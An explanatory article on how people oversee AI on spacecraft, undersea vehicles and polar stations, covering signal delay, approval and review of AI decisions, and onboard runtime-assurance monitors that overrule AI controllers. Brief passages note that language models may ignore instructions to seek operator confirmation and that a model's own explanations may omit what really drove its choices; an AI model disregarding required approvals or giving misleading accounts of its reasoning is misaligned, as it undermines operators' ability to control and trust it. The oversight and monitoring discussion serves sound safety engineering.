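# Human control of AI on spacecraft, undersea vehicles and polar stations

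## How delay and lost contact limit human control

Human control of AI on remote systems means how people oversee, stop and change the software on machines that nobody can reach in time to intervene by hand. The problem is most acute for three kinds of machine: spacecraft, including satellites, deep-space probes and rovers on other planets; uncrewed undersea vehicles with no cable to a ship; and unattended polar stations, which record weather, ice or the upper atmosphere through months without a visit. All of them run software that keeps them working between contacts with people. Much of it follows a fixed script, but some is onboard AI, meaning software that plans, classifies or controls by search or by a learned model, as when a rover works out its own path between rocks.

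Operators monitor such a machine through telemetry, the measurements and status reports it sends back, and control it through commands. A command can take effect on arrival, or operators can send a command sequence, a timed list of instructions that the machine carries out later without further contact. On a spacecraft, the flight software, the programs that run the onboard computers, carries out these commands. Both telemetry and commands require a contact window, a period when the machine and its operators can exchange signals. NASA's Perseverance rover, for example, routinely receives its commands directly from Earth each Martian morning and sends 99.9% of its science data through passing orbiters, according to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL).

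Commands can also do damage. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* gives the examples of a command sequence that accidentally turns off a craft's radio receiver and one that switches on more equipment than the power source can supply. According to NASA, the Voyager 1 team told the probe in October 2024 to turn on a heater for which it should have had ample power. The command triggered the probe's fault protection, the onboard routines that detect a fault and respond with prepared actions. The team learned of this only when it could not find the probe's signal.

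### Delay, gaps and low data rates

Accounts of remote control often run together three obstacles that have different causes and different remedies.

Signal delay is the time a message takes to travel. For spacecraft, the minimum delay is the light time, the time a radio signal takes to go one way between Earth and the craft, and no engineering can reduce it. NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?* gives light times of 1.3 seconds for the Moon and between 3 and 22 minutes for Mars, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits. For Voyager 1, launched in 1977 and now farther away than any other human-made object, the light time reached 24 hours on 18 November 2026. NASA could confirm the crossing only the next day, when the signal reached Earth, as Boucher reported in *Voyager 1 reaches one light-day from Earth* (2026). Equipment adds further delay. Apollo crews on the Moon had a round-trip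 delay of about 3 seconds, but Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, in *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions*, expect 5 to 14 seconds for the Artemis lunar missions because of added delays in the Deep Space Network, NASA's worldwide set of large antennas. Ordinary radio fades within metres in seawater, so undersea vehicles use sound, which travels at about 1.5 kilometres per second. A message to a vehicle 3 kilometres away takes about 2 seconds, longer than a radio signal takes to reach the Moon.

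A gap in contact is a period in which no messages get through. Often something solid blocks the signal. The Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, for example, spends about a third of each orbit behind Mars as seen from Earth, according to NASA. *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission* (Badger, Higbee and colleagues, 2018) examines a ship that waits empty in low Mars orbit while its crew works on the surface. It assumes that the ship is out of contact for one hour of every two-hour orbit, and for two to three weeks when Mars passes behind the Sun. Some gaps are deliberate, and the same study describes a plan to limit communications with an uncrewed station near the Moon to 8 hours a week, partly to practise for deep space.

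A low data rate limits how much information people can exchange with a craft, even while they are in contact. NASA gave the direct link from a Mars rover to Earth as roughly 500 to 32,000 bits per second, against up to 2 million from the rover to an orbiter overhead. A one-megabyte picture would take almost four and a half hours at the lowest of those rates and four seconds at the highest. But the rover can use the faster link for only about eight minutes at a time, while the orbiter is in view. The International Space Station, by contrast, sends all its sensor data to the ground, where people do nearly all the analysis, as Badger and colleagues point out. When the link is too slow for that, software on the craft has to select which data people see.

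In the extreme case, operators receive a signal that carries no data. Voyager 1 stopped sending science and engineering data in November 2026, and its team noticed the fault on the 14th, according to NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026). Antennas on Earth still picked up the carrier wave. Jspace News' *Voyager 1 passed one light-day amid a data outage* (2026) explains that this meant the probe was still pointing at Earth and its transmitter still worked. Five days after noticing the fault, the engineers had not found the cause.

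| Link | One-way signal time | What typically interrupts contact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low Earth orbit | A few thousandths of a second | Each ground station sees the satellite for about ten minutes per pass; relay satellites can fill the gaps |
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | The Moon itself, for craft on the far side without a relay |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | About an hour per low orbit; two to three weeks when Mars is behind the Sun |
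| Saturn | Well over an hour | The planet and its moons; shared antenna time |
| Voyager 1 | 24 hours | Shared antenna time; scheduled contacts a day apart in October 2026 |
| Acoustic link under water | About 0.7 seconds per kilometre | Range and noise; many vehicles must surface to report fully |
| Satellite link from a polar station | Under 0.3 seconds | Satellite coverage, winter power and the station's own transmission timetable |

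The times for low Earth orbit, the acoustic link and the polar station are calculated from distance and the speed of light or sound, and processing in the equipment adds to them. The polar station's signal delay is close to zero, but if the station transmits only once a day to save its batteries, its operators can go longer without contact than those of a Mars rover.

### How long a human response takes

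The time between a fault on a remote machine and the arrival of a human answer is the sum of five parts:

T = w1 + L + h + w2 + L

Here w1 is the wait for a window in which the machine can send its telemetry, L is the one-way travel time of the signal, whether light or sound, h is the time people need to understand the problem and prepare a command, and w2 is the wait for a window in which they can send it. L is counted twice, once for the telemetry and once for the command.

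Take an invented but ordinary Mars case. A fault occurs just after a contact window closes, and the next one is 8 hours off. The signal takes 20 minutes. The team needs 3 hours, then waits 8 hours for its chance to transmit, and the command takes another 20 minutes:

8 h + 20 min + 3 h + 8 h + 20 min = 19 h 40 min

Only 40 minutes of that, about 3%, is signal travel. If Mars were at its nearest, with a light time of 3 minutes, the total would still be 19 hours and 6 minutes. At the original distance, relay satellites that cut each wait to 2 hours would reduce the total to 7 hours and 40 minutes. So for Mars, at least, the schedule limits control far more than the speed of light does, contrary to the popular view.

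The invented figures are not especially pessimistic. *Mission Operations of the Mars Exploration Rovers*, which describes the teams behind the rovers Spirit and Opportunity, gives a turnaround of 18 hours or less for assessing the day's data, making the next plan and checking the commands. In the example, the corresponding parts, h and w2, total 11 hours. The rover teams' figure is for routine planning, though, and a team facing an emergency could presumably skip some steps.

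T leaves things out, and nearly all of them make the real delay longer. T ends when the command arrives, so operators who want to know whether the command worked must wait for another window and another light time, which could bring the total to 28 hours in the Mars case. T also covers only one look at the telemetry, so if the team has to ask the machine for more data before deciding, the cycle runs again. A low data rate adds time too, because h cannot really begin until enough telemetry has come in.

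For Voyager 1, the signal delay L is far larger than any other delay. Jspace News calculated that engineers must wait at least two days to see the result of any test. In October 2026 the Deep Space Network failed to detect the probe at two scheduled contacts 24 hours apart. The signal returned a day after the second, before the team had sent any troubleshooting command and before one could have reached the probe. NASA JPL's *NASA's Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026) reports that one group of thrusters had gone offline and its backups had turned on, a swap that the onboard computers make automatically. The engineers had not yet established why contact was lost.

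### Time to irreversible harm

Whether T is short enough depends on how fast a fault does damage. Badger and colleagues use a measure called time to criticality, which runs from the first sign of a problem to the point where it critically affects operations if nobody responds. A stricter measure is the time to irreversible harm, which runs until the damage can't be repaired. If that time is longer than T, people on Earth can deal with the fault; otherwise, only something on board can.

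A two-day exchange of signals hardly matters for managing the Voyager probes' power supply, because it declines slowly. Each of the two probes loses about 4 watts a year as its plutonium decays. The team spent months preparing to swap three devices on Voyager 1 for lower-power alternatives and finished in September 2026, well before the summer of 2027, when it might otherwise have had to switch off another instrument.

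Morgan gives the opposite case, from the Cassini spacecraft at Saturn. If a valve controlling high-pressure gas failed to close properly after the craft had pressurised its tanks, the pressure would climb quickly. It could reach a catastrophic level before the first measurement showing the fault got to Earth, since Cassini's signals took well over an hour to arrive. The harm would come within the first L, so even a perfect ground team, with both waits and the analysis cut to zero, could not prevent it.

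JPL's rule for dividing work between the spacecraft and people follows from this comparison. Morgan advises putting an automatic response on board only where a response from the ground is not feasible or practical, or where the craft must act within a set time after detecting the fault. People handle everything else, and even after an automatic response they diagnose the failure and return the craft to normal operations. The rule is conservative and predates most onboard AI, but it applies whatever kind of software causes the fault. A bad plan from a learned model is another fault that leaves a limited time before irreversible harm. That harm could be a day of science lost to a poor choice of rock to photograph, or it may be the loss of the rover after a poor choice of route near a cliff edge.

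Engineers who cannot shorten T can often lengthen the time before a fault becomes critical. For their empty ship in Mars orbit, Badger and colleagues required at least several hours between the first sign of trouble in any subsystem and a critical effect, so that the crew on the surface could still step in while Earth was out of reach. Simpler connections between subsystems and sturdier materials provide some of that time. Shutting down part of a faulty subsystem to protect the rest also helps, as does putting the whole craft into safe mode, a low-power, predictable state in which it stops its activities and waits for operators.

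### Who takes over as delay grows

Crewed spaceflight offers the most direct evidence of how communication delay shifts authority from the ground to the crew. More than 80 specialists on the ground monitor the International Space Station at any moment. Parisi and colleagues examined how real emergencies on the station and Apollo missions would have unfolded under longer delays. When the round-trip delay is near zero, ground controllers hold almost full command. At about 3 seconds, the crew takes over piloting and other manual control, as it did on the Apollo lunar lander. At 5 to 10 seconds, controllers would in some incidents have been unable to catch a crew member's mistake in time. At one to five minutes, the crew would probably have to make some urgent decisions alone. At around ten minutes, the crew would handle all moment-to-moment work, while controllers would plan and analyse. The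 conclusions for delays above 3 seconds are judgements based on replayed transcripts, since no crew has yet flown with such delays.

In 2013, a cooling pump on the International Space Station shut down. A flight controller began the restart procedure at once while the crew carried on with its day, and the repair took a spacewalk and 12 days of round-the-clock work on the ground. On a spacecraft 20 light-minutes from Earth, a crew of four would have had to sort through about 30 alarms and restart the pump themselves, because ground controllers would not have risked sending commands to a vehicle whose current state they did not know.

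*Autonomous Mission Operations*, by Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues, describes a NASA experiment from May and June 2012 on how delay affects crews and mission control. Crews of four worked through a two-hour schedule in a mock-up habitat in Houston, supported by a control room of eight positions. The astronauts and flight controllers were experienced NASA staff. The schedule stayed the same while the experimenters varied the one-way delay and, in some runs, added equipment failures or a medical emergency. With a delay of 300 seconds, crews completed on average only about one activity fewer out of 12 than with a delay of 50 seconds. But with the space station's usual tools, their average workload rating rose from about 3.25 to 4.1, on a scale where anything above 3 means the workload should be reduced, and both crews and controllers found it harder to coordinate.

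A second set of runs added text messages, a shared display of each procedure's progress, and software that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. Coordination became easier, and the crews' workload no longer rose with the delay. Practice may explain part of this, because the same crews had already run the same scenarios with the old tools. The runs also simulated a quiet day, with no manoeuvres planned. One crew member reported finishing a procedure the software had recommended before the ground confirmed the choice, so the ground was reviewing the decision after the fact, although nobody had decided to work that way.

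In these studies, the authority that ground controllers give up goes to trained people. A probe, an undersea vehicle or a polar station in winter has no crew, so the authority goes to software.

### Four powers

Human control involves four separate powers, to see, approve, stop and change, and delay affects each differently. Operators see what the machine is doing through telemetry, which is at least one light time old when it arrives and may have waited hours for a window before that. They can approve a sequence well ahead of time by checking it before they send it, but if the machine must instead stop and wait for approval, each request adds at least T. In a case like Cassini's valve, the power to stop is the most limited, because a command to halt is useless if it arrives after the harm, so some of the stopping has to happen on board. The power to change covers new instructions, flight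 software and AI models. Changes can usually wait for a good window, but a large file may need many windows, and a mistake in it can cut off the contact operators would need to correct it.

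## Approving, delegating and reviewing an AI's decisions

Operators of distant machines give most approvals in advance, either by checking a plan before they send it or by specifying what the craft may decide alone. Afterwards they review the craft's record of what it did. Most missions combine all three methods, and the balance depends on how much the craft decides for itself.

### The European scale of autonomy

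European space projects describe this with a four-level scale from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), which writes common engineering standards for the field. The scale's current version is in ECSS (2025), a standard on what operators must be able to do with an uncrewed spacecraft in flight.

| Level | What the craft does | What people settle in advance |
| --- | --- | --- |
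| E1 | Follows commands from the ground in real time, with a few stored commands for safety | Each command |
| E2 | Runs a stored, timed list of operations | The whole list |
| E3 | Adapts to events by running prepared procedures | Which events count, and the response to each |
| E4 | Replans its own activities to meet goals | The goals, and the limits on how the craft may pursue them |

ECSS defines the levels by what the craft can do, and the right-hand column is an inference from those definitions. At higher levels, people approve something more general. An engineer can read every command in an E2 plan before it leaves Earth, but at E4 most of the commands don't exist yet when the craft receives its goals.

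The scale does not mention AI. A craft can reach E3 with fixed scripts alone, and adding a learned model that only sorts pictures may not change its level.

ECSS also reserves some powers for the ground at every level. Operators must be able to switch each autonomous function on or off separately, and in normal operation a function they switch off stays off until they switch it back on. Designers must set a number of hours within which the craft will never need an answer from Earth, which makes comparing T with the time to irreversible harm a design requirement. The craft must also continue its routine work without contact for a set number of days. For deep-space missions this is typically 10 days plus the longest blackout while the craft is behind the Sun, so a Mars mission would need roughly 24 to 31 days.

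### How people approved the drives that Claude planned

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 metres and then 246 metres on Mars along routes that an AI model had drafted on Earth. The model, Anthropic's Claude, can interpret pictures as well as text. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes these as the first AI-planned drives on another world.

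Human drivers normally plan a rover's route by studying the terrain and laying out waypoints, the fixed places where the rover receives its next set of instructions. Waypoints are usually no more than 100 metres apart. Mistakes can be irreversible. In 2009 the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap and never moved again, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*.

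JPL's engineers first gave Claude the data and experience they had gathered over years of driving. Claude then analysed high-resolution orbital images and ground-slope data to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. It joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised its own draft and revised the waypoints. It wrote the route as commands in Rover Markup Language, which engineers had developed for the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity.

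The engineers ran those commands through a digital twin, a software replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. The simulation tested whether the commands suited the flight software, projected the rover's position along the route and looked for hazards. The engineers also reviewed the route themselves and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. In a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side, for example, ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen showed the ripples more clearly, and the engineers divided the route there more precisely than Claude had.

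The team then sent the plan to the rover. The signal took about 20 minutes to arrive, so nobody could steer it live. Between waypoints the rover relied on AutoNav, its own navigation software, which finds a way around obstacles but has only the view from where the rover stands and can't plan far ahead. The second drive took two and a half hours. NASA's map of it shows seven waypoints and an actual track very close to the planned one.

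JPL delegated drafting the route to Claude and making small detours to AutoNav, but kept the decision to send the plan. Claude had no part in the drive once the rover was moving. The ECSS scale measures autonomy on the craft, and the new AI was on the ground, so Perseverance was no more autonomous on that scale than usual. It followed stored waypoints (E2) and adapted to the rocks in its way (E3), as it would have with a route from a human driver.

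JPL's release describes the route as created "without the input of human route planners", which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of the corridor unless the phrase refers only to the first draft. The release also states that Claude used the same imagery and data as human planners, although the drivers evidently had ground-level pictures that Claude lacked.

Two successful drives are little evidence that such routes are safe. Neither account compares Claude's routes with human planners' routes over the same ground. The engineers estimate that using Claude will halve route-planning time, according to Anthropic, which sells the model. If they are right, checking will make up a larger share of the human work, and a check adds most when the checker knows something the drafter didn't. At the corridor, for example, people improved the plan because they had a second set of pictures. A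 simulation can show that commands are valid and that the rover should cope with the slopes in its terrain model, but it can't reveal a hazard missing from the terrain data.

### Approving one command at a time

Some designs require much more frequent approval. *Conceptual Use and Architecture of LLM-Agents in Satellite Operations* (Campanelli and Hiebl, 2025) describes an assistant built at the German Aerospace Center from language models running on local computers and connected to a simulated satellite. The assistant monitors telemetry, looks up the relevant procedure and works out what may be wrong. When it proposes a command, it shows the operator the command and the reason for it, such as switching off a non-essential device because power is low. It then waits until the operator clicks "Confirm" or "Reject".

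This is close to E1, and it works because the assistant and the operator are both on the ground. If the assistant were on a craft at Mars, a repair with five confirmations would take more than 38 hours, even with the better relay service in the earlier Mars example. An operator could approve all five steps at once, but would then approve the later steps without seeing the results of the earlier ones.

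The location of the approval step also matters. In Campanelli and Hiebl's design, written instructions require the assistant to ask the operator first, and the assistant itself sends the command once it has the answer. Language models don't always follow instructions, so it would be safer if the program that transmits commands refused any command without a recorded confirmation.

### Remote Agent: a whole spacecraft for 35 hours

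NASA tried E4 delegation on the probe Deep Space 1 in May 1999. Its operators handed control to Remote Agent, an onboard AI with a planner that turned goals into a schedule, an executive that carried out the schedule, and a diagnosis program that compared the craft's behaviour with a model of how it should behave. None of these used learned models like today's. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) explain in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the operators told the software which goals to reach in a given period, but not what to do at each instant. JPL's *Futuristic Software Demonstrated on Deep Space 1 Wins NASA Award* gives the example of firing the main engine as needed to stay on the desired trajectory.

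Remote Agent had permission to take pictures of asteroids for navigation, turn the craft, run the ion engine, drop low-priority goals it could not reach, and replan after a failure. But it could run the engine for only about 12 hours, because the probe had to meet an asteroid in July. The mission's managers also did not want it to switch off the camera, because they feared the effect on temperatures on board. The experimenters had already planned to simulate a camera switch stuck in the "on" position, so they left that simulated fault in place for the whole run, and Remote Agent planned as if the switch were broken.

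All communication between Remote Agent and the rest of the flight software went through one small program, which could cut the link and then stop Remote Agent. A single command from the ground or from the craft's fault protection could trigger this. According to Nayak and colleagues, this arrangement convinced the mission team that controllers could easily regain control of the craft. If a problem was too serious to solve on board, the software was to stop trying and wait for controllers on Earth, according to JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*.

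Testing served as approval in advance, since nobody could read plans that the software had not yet made. The team found and fixed more than 800 bugs in six months on its simplest simulators. It ran only 10 tests in four weeks on one of the most realistic testbeds, which could not run faster than real time. As the flight came closer, even good fixes became risky, because each one changed software that had already passed its tests. A review board turned down 18 of 66 proposed changes, including 6 of the last 10. The team often preferred to restrict the scenario so that a known bug would not come up.

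The run began on the morning of 17 May. Around 7 the next morning, the team saw that Remote Agent had not ordered the engine to stop when it should have. Telemetry showed that the software was otherwise working normally and that the craft was in no apparent danger. The controllers used low-level commands to get more information from Remote Agent, then ended the experiment. By late afternoon they had found the cause, a deadlock in which two parts of the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other. It could occur only if certain steps happened in an unlucky order. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* reports that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the deadlock.

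The programmers quickly wrote a patch. The mission's managers declined to send it because it had not been tested enough, but they accepted a new six-hour scenario that the team designed and tested in about 10 hours. They judged that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in so short a run, and the team prepared a procedure in case it did. On the Friday, Remote Agent took control again. Some supporting software failed to confirm a change in the engine's state, so Remote Agent halted the engine's start-up, and from then on its information about the craft was wrong. The error was harmless, and the experiment met the last of its formal objectives after 29 hours of operation in the first run and 6 in the second.

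A 100% score on those objectives was possible despite two unplanned failures in 35 hours because the objectives listed abilities to demonstrate and set no target for reliability. The deadlock also exposed a weakness in controls that check only outgoing commands, since the problem was a command that was never sent. People caught it because they knew roughly when the engine should stop, and they had time because a few extra hours of gentle thrust did no damage.

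### Narrower permissions

Later missions mostly delegated less, but for much longer. NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite ran the Autonomous Sciencecraft software from the early 2000s until the satellite was retired in 2017. The software examined pictures on board for volcanic heat, floods, changes in ice, and cloud. If a picture met the scientists' criteria, the onboard planner could replace a less important observation with another look at the same place. In 2004 the software detected heat at Mount Erebus, an Antarctic volcano, and scheduled a follow-up picture without waiting for anyone on the ground.

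This was also E4, because the satellite rewrote its own schedule, but it was choosing where to point a camera. A false alarm about a volcano meant losing one picture of something else. Scientists supplied the possible targets, their priorities and the detection rules. The software checked its plans against the satellite's operating limits, and the ordinary fault protection stayed in place beneath it.

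AEGIS, which selects rocks for Mars rovers to study but does not drive the rovers, has an even smaller job. After a drive, a rover often has hours of daylight and power left before scientists have seen where it is. JPL's *Laser Targeting AI Yields More Mars Science* explains that AEGIS uses this time, when the rover would otherwise wait for a decision from Earth. It takes a picture, finds the outlines of rocks, measures their size, shape and brightness, and ranks them against a profile scientists can adjust. Then it points an instrument, usually one that fires a laser at a rock to find out what it is made of. It can also correct the aim at a target people have chosen, so that the laser hits a narrow mineral vein.

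Before pointing the instrument, AEGIS discards targets that would turn it too close to the Sun and checks for collisions with the rover's arm and suspension. According to JPL, no action that AEGIS commanded on Perseverance had ever triggered the rover's built-in safety protections. By 11 May 2026, AEGIS had selected 596 targets for the rover Curiosity and 293 for Perseverance. In its first year of routine use on Curiosity, more than 93% of its choices were the kind of material the scientists preferred, compared with about 24% expected from aiming blind. The laser's average rate rose about 22%, from 255 to 311 shots per Martian day.

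Those percentages measure agreement with a preference that people wrote down, and that preference could exclude something interesting. AEGIS also influences decisions that it has no authority to make. In one case, measurements of nearby rocks that the software had picked showed that they lacked the chemistry the team was after, so the team decided to drive on without taking a sample.

The newest example is a general-purpose model on Loft Orbital's satellite YAM-9, which reached orbit on 28 November 2025 (Loft Orbital, *YAM-9*, 2025). In April 2026 the satellite ran Gemma 3, a small Google DeepMind model that can interpret images, inside NAVI-Orbital, a program that JPL and Loft Orbital developed together. Operators can tell the model in plain English what to look for. It sorts each picture into a category such as beach, mountain or residential area, describes the scene and answers follow-up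 questions. Gemma 3 interpreted pictures, whereas other neural networks have directly controlled a satellite's attitude.

ScienceAlert reports 88.2% accuracy on 7,960 images in ground tests, or roughly 940 errors. The only results from orbit are two live captures, too few to give an accuracy figure. The developers did not test adversarial prompts, which are instructions written to make a model misbehave. They say their findings show that the approach is feasible but do not show that it is robust.

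A mislabelled picture of a beach does no harm to the satellite, but it may matter a good deal to anyone who relies on the label. Loft Orbital wants satellites that watch a coastline for oil spills and report only when they find something, which would permit the model to decide what people never see.

### What a narrow link can carry for review

A useful record of an AI's decisions can be small. Suppose each entry takes 200 bytes, enough for the time, the software version, the option chosen, its score and the best alternative. At 500 bits per second, the slowest direct rate from a Mars rover to Earth, a thousand entries would take about 53 minutes to send, while a one-megabyte picture would take hours. Over Deep Space 1's downlink of about 4,000 bits per second, the log would take under 7 minutes and the picture about 33 minutes.

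The communications link can easily carry an AI's decisions, but often not the evidence behind them. The craft therefore usually sends a summary first and stores the rest until someone asks for it. ECSS distinguishes two levels of onboard storage. At level D1, the craft stores essential data, including event reports, to cover a failure or a loss of contact with the ground. At D2, it stores all data, including science data. At either level, it must report every autonomous action that changes its configuration or needs a human response. An anomaly report must identify the anomaly, give the time, and include the data that led the software to detect it, either a single snapshot or a longer history.

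ECSS also requires that operators can read any parameter an autonomous function uses. This helps engineers a lot in understanding a planner like Remote Agent's, because they can read its goals, its rules and the state it assumes the craft is in. The requirement is much less helpful for a large learned model. Operators could retrieve the input picture, the output label and every model weight, and still not know why the model mistook a flooded field for a lake.

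Language models can write out their reasons, and text can be sent quickly even over a slow link. A thousand words is about 6,000 bytes, which takes about a minute and a half to send at 500 bits per second. *AI Space Cortex* (Touma, Daş and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for landers on icy moons, so far tested only on the ground. Its "explanation engine" shows operators the AI's reasoning and any faults it has found. Such explanations help a reviewer find the decisions worth checking. They are weaker as evidence, because the same model writes them and may leave out what actually drove the choice.

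It's often better to keep the exact inputs and rerun the same software on Earth. When Remote Agent made its first plan in space aboard Deep Space 1, telemetry showed its search taking a different course from the one in ground tests. The team traced the difference to a file of asteroid targets that differed between the craft and the testbed, so the software was working correctly on a slightly different problem. A rerun would have been much less useful for diagnosing Remote Agent's deadlock, which depended on split-second timing and had not appeared in thousands of earlier runs.

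An AI's omissions are the hardest of its decisions to review. If YAM-9's successors send down only the pictures that a model flags, operators will need a way to check the rejected ones, such as having the craft send a random sample of them. If reviewers find no mistakes in a sample of n pictures, they can be 95% confident that the share of mistakes among all rejected pictures is below about 3/n, which is 1% for a sample of 300.

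Reviewing a random sample of a model's decisions is a poor way to check whether it detects rare targets. If only one picture in 10,000 shows an oil spill, a random sample of 300 will probably contain no spills, and the result would look the same even if the model had missed every one. To test for that, operators need to collect pictures of known spills beforehand and run the model on them.

### Whether review can replace approval

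*Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027*, an opinion piece about military satellites in The Space Review, proposes reviewing a satellite's decisions afterwards when delay or jamming rules out human approval. Under this approach, which the piece calls deferred accountability, the satellite would record each decision in a tamper-evident log, and the chain of command would audit the log once contact returned. The piece promotes a particular framework and reports no test of it.

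Its opening case is an early-warning satellite in geosynchronous orbit that has seconds to dodge an approaching craft, and it says a "massive light-time delay" leaves no time to ask for approval. But a radio signal covers the roughly 36,000 kilometres from that orbit to the ground in about 0.12 seconds. In this scenario, people take too long to notice the threat, work out what it is and get authority to respond. That time is h in the formula for T, and unlike the signal's travel time, a military service can shorten it by training its staff and settling the rules of response beforehand. Jamming is a stronger case for the proposal because it can make approval impossible.

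Reviewers can use a log to find out who set the rules, identify a bad rule and support a decision to narrow the software's permission, but a log can't undo a manoeuvre that another country has read as an attack. Cryptographic protection can show that nobody changed an entry after the software wrote it, but not that the entry was complete or correct. A satellite lost because its software made a bad decision may never send its log.

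The same piece also proposes written thresholds for when a satellite may act alone, and hardware locks that constrain it. The proposal relies mainly on these decisions, which people make in advance. The audit then checks whether the software kept to them and whether they were sensible.

Review alone is enough when a mistake does little harm and the next decision can be better. This is true of AEGIS, because a wasted laser shot uses only a little time and power, and the scientists can adjust the profile before the next drive. People have to approve an irreversible action itself or set the conditions for it before contact ends. ECSS has a simple version of this rule for the most dangerous changes of operating mode. The craft must block any change it is not designed to make, and only the ground can override the block.

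Approving an AI's decisions would be harder on a lander on Jupiter's moon Europa. Touma and colleagues describe a lander concept that would run on a battery it cannot recharge and could reach Earth for about 40 hours of every 85-hour orbit. Waiting for approval would use up some of its limited battery life even if nothing went wrong. The lander's software might have to decide when to stop all other work and spend the remaining energy on sending data to Earth. That choice can't be reversed, and the right moment may come while the lander is out of contact. People could still set the battery level at which the lander must make this switch, and let the software decide only what to do until then.

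Review has a larger role in deciding how much to delegate next. Remote Agent's team planned to begin with a 12-hour run on a plan made on the ground, then let the software plan for itself. They lost time and had to skip the first run. AEGIS was introduced more slowly. It began selecting targets for a camera on Opportunity in 2010. Engineers sent it to Curiosity in October 2015, and the science team began using it routinely in May 2016. Operators first used it on Perseverance in May 2022 and gained more adjustable settings in February 2023. Over a later period of 83 Martian days, the team included AEGIS in 45 of the 48 plans it sent, and in 35 of those AEGIS picked at least half of the laser's targets.

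## Onboard monitors that can overrule an AI controller

A neural network that steers a spacecraft issues commands faster than people on Earth can check them. Engineers also can't prove beforehand that it will always behave well, because the mathematical methods for doing so still work only on small problems over short periods. They can still fly such a controller by using runtime assurance, in which a simpler, separately verified component monitors the controller and overrules it when it is about to break a safety limit.

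This technique saved a human pilot in May 2016, when a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a tight turn. The jet fell from 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As the instructor called over the radio for the third time, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the case to introduce the idea, treating the pilot as the controller that nobody can fully verify. The system responded to the jet's flight path and did not need information about why the jet was diving. A monitor for a neural network likewise works without access to the network's reasoning, so engineers can change the network without verifying the monitor again.

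### What counts as safe

A monitor needs an exact definition of safety, and "has not hit anything" is too weak. A craft 10 metres from an obstacle and closing at 1 m/s has not hit anything yet, but if its brakes are weak it certainly will. Engineers therefore define a safe set, which contains only states from which the craft can stay out of trouble indefinitely. They describe it with a function h of the craft's state x (its position, speed and so on), chosen so that the craft is in the safe set whenever

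h(x) ≥ 0

From every state in the set, at least one command that the craft can actually carry out must keep it in the set.

Take a craft heading straight for an obstacle at distance d, with closing speed v and maximum braking a. It needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, and that must not exceed d. This gives

h = 2ad − v² ≥ 0, or v ≤ √(2ad)

If the craft can brake at 0.01 m/s² and is 50 m away, it may close at no more than √(2 × 0.01 × 50) = 1 m/s. At 12.5 m the limit is 0.5 m/s. Stopping from 1 m/s takes 100 seconds, less than the time light takes to reach Mars at its nearest, so nobody on Earth could order the braking in time.

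Most spacecraft move in more complicated ways, and engineers often can't write down h for them. The monitor can instead simulate a backup manoeuvre at each step and accept the AI's command only if the manoeuvre would still end somewhere safe after the command is carried out. This takes more onboard computing, and the simulation becomes less reliable the further ahead it runs.

### Switching and filtering

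A switching monitor passes on the AI's commands until one would take the craft out of the safe set, then gives control to a backup controller. On the F-16 the backup is a single manoeuvre, which pilots trust partly because they would do the same themselves. For a spacecraft working near another, the backup could be to move onto a path that circles the other craft at a safe distance and needs no thrust to maintain.

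A filtering monitor keeps the AI in control but alters its command as little as possible. At each step it solves a small optimisation problem:

choose u to minimise (u − u_AI)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here u_AI is the acceleration that the AI commanded and u is the one that the thrusters receive. The constant α limits how fast the craft may use up its safety margin h. If α is 0.05 per second, the craft can lose no more than 5% of its remaining margin each second. For the braking craft, counting acceleration towards the obstacle as positive, the condition becomes

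u ≤ αh/(2v) − a

Suppose the AI wrongly commands an acceleration of 0.005 m/s² towards the obstacle from 50 m away. The two monitors respond differently depending on the closing speed:

| Closing speed | Switching monitor | Filtering monitor (α = 0.05 per second) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 m/s | Passes the command | Passes the command |
| 0.8 m/s | Passes the command | Reduces it to 0.00125 m/s² |
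| 0.9 m/s | Passes the command | Replaces it with braking at about 0.0047 m/s² |
| 1.0 m/s | Full braking | Full braking |

Both prevent the collision. The switch waits longer before intervening, but then does so abruptly, and near the limit it can flip rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out equipment. Designers can stop the flipping with a latch, which keeps the backup in control until a release condition is met. If that condition is a person's approval, every intervention on a distant craft lasts at least T, the time a human response takes.

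Designers can also build the limits into the AI's training, but that doesn't guarantee the AI will keep to them. Arora, Lima and Olivares-Mendez (2026), in *Massively GPU Accelerated Reinforcement Learning with Constraints for Autonomous Spacecraft Docking*, trained a network on 17 operating limits for docking and gave it no monitor. In simulation it captured its target in 78.7% of attempts. The network still broke limits, though only a third as often as a conventional controller, which captured the target every time. A craft that must never exceed a set closing speed therefore still needs something to enforce that limit.

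### The AFRL flight

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) has flown a neural network alongside monitors of this kind. AFRL (2026) announced in July that the network had controlled the bus of a CubeSat, a small satellite built to a standard size. The bus is the satellite itself, as opposed to the instruments it carries. AFRL trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error in simulation, and uploaded it by radio. Within a single orbit, roughly an hour and a half, the network pointed the satellite as its mission required and avoided hazardous conditions without human intervention.

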